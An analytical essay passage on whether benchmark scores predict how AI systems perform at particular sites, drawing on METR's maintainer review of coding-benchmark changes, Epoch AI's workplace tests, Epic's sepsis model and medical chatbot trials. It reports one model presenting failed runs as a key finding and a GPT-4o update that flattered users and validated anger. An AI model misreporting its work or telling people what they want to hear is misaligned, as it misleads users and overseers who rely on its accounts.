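Differences in sites' instructions, tools and data are a more serious limit. The digital bank Nubank tests its customer service agents in simulated conversations before releasing them to customers. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), these tests caught failed tool calls and a server that lacked the component for reading the model's requests to use a tool. Other companies' reports would not have mentioned that server. Even Nubank's own simulation can miss faults in the real systems behind tools that can change a customer's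 records, because it replaces those tools with stand-ins.

A pool can record such conditions, but each one reduces the number of sites a report applies to. Suppose a failure occurs only with a model version that half of the 500 sites use, a form-reading program that a tenth use and a code that one in fifty uses. If these are unrelated, the report applies to an average of 500 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.5 sites, so it probably helps only the site that sent it. This supports Hayek's point about particular circumstances, but it supports his point about change only where a site keeps altering its setup, since a fault in a template that nobody changes will recur every day.

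Failure patterns do change when models are updated. A 2024 study, whose questions Churilov reused, found that models invented packages more often in JavaScript than in Python, and that open models did so at a rate of 21.7%, compared with 5.2% for commercial ones. By 2026, all five models Churilov tested did worse in Python, and the one open model among them, at 4.8%, was in the same range as the others. A programmer still relying on the 2024 findings would check the wrong language more carefully. Users may not know that a model has changed. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2, but some replies were labeled as coming from a V4 model.

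Still, a model update is easier to handle than the changes Hayek had in mind, which were countless small ones that different people make without telling anyone. A model changes when its developer changes it, so the developer knows the date and can rerun every old report as a test before release. Churilov's five models and the year-old reports about them may be out of date by now, but the questions that exposed the failures still work as tests for the next model.

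A model's suggestions can become more dangerous to follow without becoming more likely. Of the 2,282 package names that didn't exist when the models suggested them in April 2026, 25 had become real packages by November, and at least one of those had contained malware. A central list can stay current only if its maintainers keep rechecking the registries. Churilov's earlier versions relied on lists from 2025, and the live check found that 161 supposedly invented names belonged to packages that had existed before the models used them.

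Hayek's point applies most strongly when people adapt to a system. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adjust their requests to a model, and that users may find new uses for it as they learn what it can do. In a clinic, a nurse who hears about the vertical dates may simply start writing them horizontally. The model's 40% error rate on vertical dates stays the same, but the share of forms that contain one falls from 5% towards zero. If she squeezes the horizontal dates into the margin, she may cause a failure that no site has reported, and the clerk will probably be the first to see it.

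## Benchmark scores compared with user judgment in software and office work

Open-source software projects accept and reject code in public, whereas clinics seldom publish what their clerks find. This makes it easier in software to compare a benchmark score with the judgment of the people who have to maintain the code. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks, takes its 500 tasks from the histories of 12 open-source projects. For each task, a model gets an old report of a problem and the code as it stood at the time, and writes a change. An automated grader then runs tests and counts the task as solved if they pass.

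The maintainers who decide which changes go into a project's code also care whether a change is readable and follows the project's conventions. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a study of how often maintainers would accept changes that pass the tests. Four maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one from Sphinx (which builds documentation) and one from pytest (which runs tests). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

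The maintainers reviewed 296 changes by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. They said whether they would accept each change and gave the main reason for each rejection. METR's per-model counts add up to 265 changes that had passed the tests. The other 31 appear to be changes that had failed, which the maintainers reviewed to check the grader.

METR kept the reviews close to normal. The maintainers reviewed the changes on GitHub, as projects usually do, and METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI. But the projects' automatic checks couldn't run on such old code, so METR told the maintainers that the changes had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the models to write any.

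### The baseline from human changes

Maintainers can disagree about what good code is, so METR also gave them 47 human changes that the projects had in fact accepted years earlier. They accepted 68% of these, or 32 of the 47. Most of their objections must have been small, since on average they rated the human changes as 90% of the way to acceptable. METR divides every acceptance rate by this baseline:

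**adjusted acceptance rate = share of tasks on which maintainers accept the model's change / 0.68**

A change that fails the tests counts as rejected. On this scale, human changes score 100%, and a model scores 50% if the maintainers accept its changes on 34% of tasks.

The models' adjusted acceptance rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below their test score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers accepted their changes on about 23%, or 34% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass, but these averages imply a share closer to 40% with the adjustment and 60% without it.

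METR's error bars treat the 68% baseline as exact, so they understate the uncertainty in the gap. The baseline comes from only 47 human changes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 80% (95% confidence interval). That would put the gap between about 15 and 29 points, so the gap is real, but 24 is a rough figure. The maintainers may also have recognised some human changes, which were already in their projects' code, or guessed from the style that others came from AI. Either could have widened the gap.

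### How the gap varies by project and model

The gap was 18 points at scikit-learn, 23 at Sphinx and 43 at pytest. If deployers subtracted 24 points from the score everywhere, their estimate would be 19 points too high for pytest and 6 points too low for scikit-learn. The difference between these two projects' gaps is more than three times its standard error, so it probably isn't chance. But a single maintainer reviewed all the pytest changes, so the data can't separate an unusually demanding project from an unusually strict reviewer. That distinction may not matter to someone who needs that reviewer's approval.

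METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

| | Changes that passed the tests (about 95 tasks) | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 min | 2 min |
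| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 min | 8 min |

The model with the best test score was also the maintainers' favourite, but the three models in the middle are in reverse order. The reversal may be noise, since METR warns that these horizons are unstable because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length. Still, GPT-5's drop fits METR's finding that its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. These results are consistent with the record of predicted scores, which were good at ruling out weak models and poor at ordering those that were close together.

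The test score did much worse as a guide to the failure rate. According to METR, the tests overstated Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon roughly sevenfold.

A failed test was far more informative than a passed one. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid solution on only one of those tasks. METR didn't choose these changes at random, so the true share of tasks with wrongly rejected solutions could be much higher. Still, the result fits what people told Hardy and colleagues in interviews, that a low score could stop a deployment but a high one was not enough to secure it.

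### Local standards and plain faults

The size of the gap doesn't show how much of it Hayek's argument explains. That depends on what the maintainers objected to, and METR sorted the objections into three main categories:

- **Core functionality:** the change doesn't solve the reported problem, or it has bugs of its own.
- **Breaks other code:** the change solves the problem but damages something else.
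- **Code quality:** the code is verbose, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

Any competent programmer who read the problem report and tried the code could tell if a change didn't solve the problem, and a better test could also detect this. The same is true of most damage to other code. An earlier METR study is consistent with this. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a set of much larger tasks. METR's own staff, who weren't maintainers of the projects, examined some of its changes and found that none was fit to accept as it stood.

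Only the code-quality category includes local knowledge in Hayek's sense, and only some of the complaints in it require such knowledge. Programmers anywhere would complain about code that takes 60 lines to do the work of ten, but only someone who knows pytest would notice that a change departs from pytest's conventions. METR's category covers both kinds of complaint, so its results don't measure how many require local knowledge.

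A project's conventions may also be easy to pass on, since open-source projects often publish them and a model working on the code can see how the rest of it looks. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the remaining problems with quality and standards. In that respect the conventions resemble the 16 rules that Pather and colleagues wrote for the South African registry, which the score left out but a few sentences could convey. It may be hardest to write down why the maintainers rejected 15 of 47 changes that their own projects had once accepted. Some of those rejections probably reflect personal taste, and some may reflect standards that have changed since. METR notes that standards may also change in future as AI writes and reviews more of the code.

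Maintainers accepted hardly more of Claude Opus 4's work than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where the older model had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, which the maintainers saw as a clear gain. A buyer who looked only at test scores would have seen a clear gain with Opus 4 and little further gain with Sonnet 4.5.

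### Flaws in the tests

Weak tests let some obvious faults through, and SWE-bench Verified has other defects. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports fundamental problems with the benchmark's design and with contamination, because models' training data had included its tasks or their solutions. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer meaningfully measured software skills. But contamination may not explain METR's gap, because a model that reproduced the original solution would probably satisfy the maintainers as well as pass the tests.

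OpenAI initially recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The pass rate of leading models on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too, using AI agents and experienced software engineers, with five engineers reviewing each suspect task. It estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

The audit found flaws that push scores in both directions. Some tests rejected correct solutions for lacking details that weren't in the instructions, and some instructions left out a requirement or led models towards the wrong behaviour. These flaws make scores too low. Other tests checked too little, which makes scores too high, and the engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of tasks. If SWE-bench Verified had a similar share, weak tests could explain at most about 9 of the 35 points in METR's unadjusted gap. Much of the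 rest would then concern qualities that tests of this kind don't measure.

OpenAI attributes the flaws to the source of the tasks. The reports and tests in a project's history were part of long conversations between people who knew the background, and programmers wrote each test with one particular change in mind. Benchmark makers then used those tests to judge every possible solution. Outside engineers could see the mismatch once they looked, so finding it took time and skill but didn't require being part of the project.

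### What METR's comparison leaves out

The models had one attempt and got no comments. A human contributor usually gets feedback and tries again, so METR warns against reading the results as a comparison between AI and people, or as a limit on what the models can do. The 24-point gap measures how far first drafts fall short without revision. In practice, a reviewer would send the draft back, which would take up some of the reviewer's time. In early 2025, METR found that open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, although leading models could already complete 40–52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. METR considers the slowdown slightly less surprising given the 24-point gap.

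METR also studied one benchmark with one scaffold, and the newest model it tested dates from September 2025, so the 24-point figure shouldn't be applied to today's models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described METR's more recent tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

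It is also unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance is growing. In METR's data, test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Epoch AI, the organisation behind the capabilities index, has compared benchmark scores with its own standards as an employer, using much newer models. It began in February 2026 with three tasks from one researcher, Anson Ho. Epoch AI counted a task as complete only if the result was good enough for Ho to want to use it, and none of the three met that standard. For instance, an AI agent handled the footnotes badly when it moved an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site.

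In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, replaced one person's verdict with a rubric, a written list of what Epoch expects of an employee on each task. A score of 100% means Epoch would be content to hand the task over. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the test gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, one attempt, and no human help.

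Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. Hong and colleagues point out that this is still a failure, since Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models may also have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time, independently of the others, it would produce a fully acceptable result about once in 75 attempts. At 82% per requirement, the rate would be about once in seven. Real faults tend to occur together, so flawless results are more common than this, but an average over requirements is still a poor guide to how many finished pieces of work an office could use.

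Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on that index.

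The gap rests on few tasks, though it looks like a clear case of a score failing to show a difference that matters at one site. If the November round had about as many tasks as October's 11, the gap would be distinguishable from zero at the usual 95% level only if the difference between the two models had a standard deviation across tasks below about 25 points. The difference could easily vary more than that across tasks as unlike each other as drawing a chart and planning an experiment. The result gives Epoch a good reason to prefer Fable 5.2 for now, but it is weak evidence about any other office.

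October's results did not match the index either. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index, 169 to 166, but the two were level on Epoch's work.

Some of this disagreement may arise because the index combines kinds of work in different proportions than an office does, a gap that public scores could close. In Lee's earlier breakdown of the index, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. An office that mostly builds data tools could have used this breakdown to decide which model to try first, without running its own tests.

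Another test of professional work ranked the November models differently from Epoch's. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks that 14 specialised firms helped make, in fields such as law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, though it did badly at software engineering. Both rankings may be right, since the two tests cover different work. But a deployer still can't assume that a test built from realistic tasks will rank models as its own staff would.

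### What Epoch's staff found in the work

Epoch's graders found particular failures that no score would have revealed. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A careful reader at any research organisation could have caught this error. This sort of failure repeats, so reporting it would help anyone who lets a model run experiments.

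Fable 5.1's faulty graphic is harder to classify. The model had many examples of Epoch's style but produced a cluttered chart, where an Epoch designer drew a simple one. The clutter is a plain fault in that most readers would probably find the chart hard to follow, but the right amount of detail depends on the publication, and an investment bank might have wanted more detail. Hong and colleagues found that models were generally worse at picking up patterns from examples than at clearly defined work such as coding. If so, a house style that exists only in past charts will be harder to teach a model than a written convention, even when the model can see all of those charts.

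In November, Hong found that models doing research tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and struggle to identify the most important results, tendencies that are not unique to Epoch.

### Turning users' judgments into central tests

A better benchmark could therefore test for most of what METR's maintainers and Epoch's staff objected to. A bug that a maintainer found can become a new test, and a written convention can become an automatic check. Epoch has in effect begun to do this with its own judgments. It turned one researcher's view of whether he would use the result into a rubric, and it now lists the tests among its benchmarks.

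Other central tests have relied on human judgment from the start. For the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, people compare an AI's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. Such scores still come from a central test, but they measure something much closer to what a client would want to know.

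Testers can also allow for differences in users' standards by grading the same work against several of them. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study in which models from late 2025 reached a grade of 7, or "minimally sufficient", on about 65% of work tasks. Their chance of a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50%, however long they had. An office that knows which grade its clients expect can use the figure for that grade. Epoch's November test also had two standards. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch expects of a contractor, but not as well as it expects of an employee.

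The method is expensive because people have to do the grading. Models would not yet grade well, since Hong found that they preferred their own output to better work by humans. A rubric also reflects the preferences of whoever wrote it, so a firm that chose a model by its score on Epoch's tasks would be selecting partly for uncluttered charts.

Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step in its daily work. Removing tasks that models already do well keeps the test difficult, but it also makes the scores understate how much of Epoch's work models could take over.

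## Benchmark scores compared with results in medicine

METR could compare only three software projects, one of which had only one reviewer. Hospitals allow a better test of how much results vary between sites, because many run the same software and record what happened to each patient.

One much-studied system predicts sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to infection that makes organs fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to many US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a statistical formula fitted to patient records, not a language model, but hospitals had the same choice as other deployers between trusting a central performance figure and testing the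 model themselves.

### Epic's figure and the first outside test

Epic reported the model's accuracy as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. For example, if two patients with sepsis have scores of 8 and 3, and three without it have scores of 1, 4 and 6, there are six pairs to compare. The 8 is higher than all three scores in the other group and the 3 is higher than only the 1, so the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67.

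Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, using data from three sites. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63 across nearly 40,000 stays at their own hospital. Singh attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic counted the cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so an alert could count as correct even if a doctor had already noticed the sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal agencies' and excluded alerts that came after a clinician had acted. Singh added that the two sides disagreed about when sepsis begins, and that Epic's analysis wasn't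 wrong.

This weakness comes from the model's design, so it would probably appear at any hospital that used the model. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a second study at the university, covering 77,000 patients. The model did no better than chance on data from before patients had any tests or treatment for sepsis. Nurses at many hospitals may have noticed that alerts tended to come after patients had received antibiotics, but a single team with good records could establish this pattern for all those hospitals.

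### Nine hospitals

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (2023), by Patrick Lyons and colleagues, examined the same model at nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters from 2020 to 2022. The AUROC varied from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72, which is still below Epic's range.

According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions at once, and more cancer patients. The researchers say this may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from very sick patients' other conditions. They suggest that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severe cases.

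If recorded features like these explain why results differ, Epic could predict a hospital's result without knowing anything else about the place. Only the remainder would need someone on the spot. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, list the sepsis rate and AUROC for each of the nine hospitals, so one can try this with the sepsis rate. The straight line that fits the nine results best is

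**predicted AUROC = 0.796 − 0.0189 × sepsis rate in per cent**

| Hospital | Sepsis rate | Measured AUROC | Predicted AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 | 0.70 | +0.02 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 | 0.70 | −0.04 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| F | 7.2% | 0.69 | 0.66 | +0.03 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 | 0.65 | +0.04 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 | 0.64 | +0.06 |
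| A | 12.0% | 0.54 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 | 0.57 | −0.01 |

The squared differences in the last column add up to 0.0138. The squared differences between each hospital and the average of the nine add up to 0.0382. The line therefore explains 1 − 0.0138/0.0382, or 64%, of the variation. On this evidence, a central office that knew only each hospital's sepsis rate could account for nearly two thirds of it.

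With nine hospitals, however, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 8% to 91%. The estimate depends almost entirely on Hospitals A and B, where about one patient in eight had sepsis. Among the other seven, the sepsis rate explains only 4% of the variation. The line also did poorly on the two Michigan studies, which weren't used to fit it. It predicts 0.67 and 0.70, but the studies found 0.63 and 0.62. Differences in how they defined sepsis may account for some of this gap. From the sepsis rate alone, Epic could therefore have warned hospitals with very high rates to expect poor performance, but it could not have told the others much.

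Not all of the unexplained part is local knowledge in Hayek's sense. Some of it may reflect features that hospitals record but the line leaves out, such as the number of cancer patients. Chance explains only a little of it, because each hospital had tens of thousands of encounters. Hospital H's AUROC of 0.60, for instance, has a confidence interval of 0.59 to 0.62. The rest would be things nobody wrote down. A hospital can still measure its shortfall without special insight, by using its records to compare old scores with what happened to its patients. But explaining why H's AUROC is so low might take someone who knows how its wards work.

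Some differences between hospitals need no fitted line at all. Patel and colleagues point out that the same alert setting gave different results in the two Michigan studies, although the AUROC was nearly the same. In the first study, 12% of alerts were right, and in the second, 8%. The share depends on the sepsis rate:

**share of alerts that are right = caught × rate / (caught × rate + false alarms × (1 − rate))**

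In the first study, 6.6% of patients had sepsis. The model caught 33% of them and raised false alarms for 17% of patients without it. With these figures, the formula gives 12% as the share of alarms that were correct. Changing only the sepsis rate, to the second study's 4.9%, lowers that share to 9%, so most of the drop was predictable from the change in sepsis rate.

When Patel and colleagues combined the nine results with the two from Michigan, the average AUROC was 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 for that average. Given the spread among the eleven results, a twelfth hospital should expect anything from about 0.50 to 0.80, a range that includes both chance performance and Epic's own figure. Developers' figures aren't always too high, though. For another Epic model, which predicts when patients on ordinary wards will deteriorate, outside studies averaged 0.79 and Epic's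 own data gave 0.80. But individual results for that model ranged from 0.63 to 0.85.

### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems that had all tuned it this way. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The old version, running silently alongside it, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

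| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC, new version | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert setting that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

As before, the model did worse at the two large referral centres, Michigan and Oregon, where sepsis was more common and more often began after admission. The alert setting needed to catch the same share of cases varied even more, from 37 at Emory to 14 at Michigan. A hospital that copied Emory's setting might therefore miss far more cases than it expected. Each hospital can find its own setting from its own records, but not from a published average.

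The last row shows a failure that is partly general and partly local. During a patient's first hour, the model can't make reliable predictions without a blood count. Epic tells its customers about this limit, which is the same at every hospital. How often this limit matters depends on how quickly a hospital draws blood and gets the result. Wong and colleagues left these patients out of their accuracy figures. If we count them as missed, a setting that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. A laboratory manager at Michigan could help, for example by speeding up the tests.

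False alarms, by contrast, were a problem at all four systems. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues note that all sepsis prediction models have this problem.

Some apparent differences between sites come from how researchers define sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of the new version at nine hospitals in Massachusetts. For the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. That spread is nearly as wide as the one across the four health systems.

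The AUROC also depends on the mix of patients. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, it was only 0.75 for patients admitted to the hospital from the emergency department. In about two thirds of all visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of those patients had sepsis. Ranking a patient with sepsis above someone with a sprained ankle is easy, as was leaving blank boxes blank in the South African trial. At MetroHealth, which had the highest AUROC of the four systems, half of all visits lasted less than about five hours, so its many short visits may explain part of its lead. A central analyst could check this by comparing only admitted patients.

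Even a single hospital may be too large a unit for evaluating a model. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined nine services in one institution. In the emergency department, 95% of the clinical measurements had a statistically significant link with sepsis, compared with only 38% in intensive care. Machine-learning models held up better across the services than scores based on fixed rules.

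Tuning a model on a hospital's records uses local circumstances without anyone having to describe them, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig would expect. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from tuning. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without tuning at three other hospitals near Boston and got 0.86, well within the range of the tuned copies. This suggests that Epic's redesign accounts for much of the improvement, although the hospitals and methods differ.

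That 0.86 came from taking each patient's highest score, which is the usual method. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62. They also simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, which is to silence further alerts for a patient for eight hours after one goes off. The AUROC then fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that mattered. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing alerts to spare the staff. A hospital's decision about silencing can therefore undo much of the model's performance, and no score for the model alone will include that effect.

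### Eye screening in Thailand

The sepsis model works from records that staff mostly make anyway, whereas Google's eye-screening system needs someone to take a good photograph. The system screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. They found that social and physical conditions there affected how well the system worked and how the nurses did their jobs.

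Pupils widen in the dark, which lets a camera capture more of the retina, so a photograph taken in a bright room can be impossible for either a specialist or a model to grade. The clinics' routines mattered too. Previously, a nurse assessed each photograph before an eye specialist reviewed it, and Beede and colleagues found that nurses varied in how well they could do this. The same system could therefore improve care more at one clinic than at another.

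*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease, and specialists re-read every image as a safeguard. The programme referred 31.5% of patients for further care. An ungradable photograph was one possible reason for referral, so a patient might need another appointment because of a poor photograph rather than a problem with the eye. Google can warn every clinic that poor photographs cause trouble, but only someone at the clinic knows whether the examination room has blinds to darken it.

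### Members of the public using chatbots

When people consult a chatbot at home, they supply all the information it has about their case and decide what to do with its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well this works in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (preprint 2025; *Nature Medicine*, February 2026).

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Another group of doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

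Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right action no more often than the group without a model, and that group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

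The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, so accuracy had already fallen by about 26 percentage points before users had an answer to consider. The researchers read 30 transcripts closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also made errors. When two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

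Accuracy fell by at least another 30 points between the conversation and the person's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions that people then listed, 39% were right, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Existing tests did not predict these results. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from a medical licensing benchmark on the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the benchmark while people using it scored below 20%. The researchers also had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients chose the right action 57% of the time, compared with about 43% for real people. How hard a scenario was for simulated patients was only weakly related to how hard it was for real people, and for naming conditions there was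 no relationship.

This is strong evidence against relying on a benchmark score, but it gives Hayek's argument little support. The failure occurred with all three models and across a sample chosen to resemble the adult population, so it isn't specific to any one site. The users also didn't know about it, because each saw at most two conversations and couldn't tell that people without a chatbot were doing better. Only researchers who compared the groups could see that. As Schwartz and Waters hoped such trials would, a central trial with real users found a failure that neither a benchmark nor the people on the spot could have found.

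### Newer medical studies

The participants used models from 2024, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether their users would benefit. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) tests nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, but uses another language model as the patient. Because simulated patients matched real ones so poorly, such a test can't establish whether newer models help real users. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that some of chatbots' failures in judging how urgently someone needs care depend on the format of the test.

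The largest of these newer studies suggests that part of the problem has a general remedy. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. For users who later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers counted a list as correct if that diagnosis was among its top five. By that measure, these four versions were on average about 27.6% more accurate than the first. A fixed set of questions from medical training worked about as well as letting the model choose its own.

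The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, already an old model, so the improvement came from how it conducted the interview. It also did fairly well in a separate panel of 1,509 people from the general US population, who had a rather different mix of illnesses. The diagnosis was in the top five 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the Fitbit users.

A developer could make this change once for everybody, without knowing anything about a particular user's home or habits. It addresses the first loss that Bean and colleagues found, in which the model never got enough information about the symptoms. Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's diagnoses, not people's decisions. Their results therefore don't show whether an interview also helps with the second loss, in which people received a correct suggestion but left it out.

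## Whether deployers can write down and report what they know

The SymptomAI researchers could check their chatbot's diagnoses only because some users later reported what a clinician had told them. A developer likewise learns of a clinic's failures only if someone there can describe the problem and makes the effort to report it. A clerk may think a batch of forms looks wrong without being able to say why, or she may know exactly what is wrong but have no reason to tell anyone outside the clinic.

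### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even the company that trains a model can find it hard to put a problem into words. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then offered in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

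Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran fixed tests covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences and how they used it. Experienced model designers talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", a term that product builders also used in interviews with van der Maden and colleagues. The test scores generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model, but some of the designers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway, and a week later called this the wrong decision.

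Users were a poor source of information about this failure. Their ratings misled OpenAI, partly because the ratings had helped to cause it. The company had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra training signal, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. If an update made 5% of conversations more flattering and 0.1% dangerous, the share of thumbs-up would probably rise. The dangerous conversations might even add to the rise, since users may well be pleased when the model endorses their anger.

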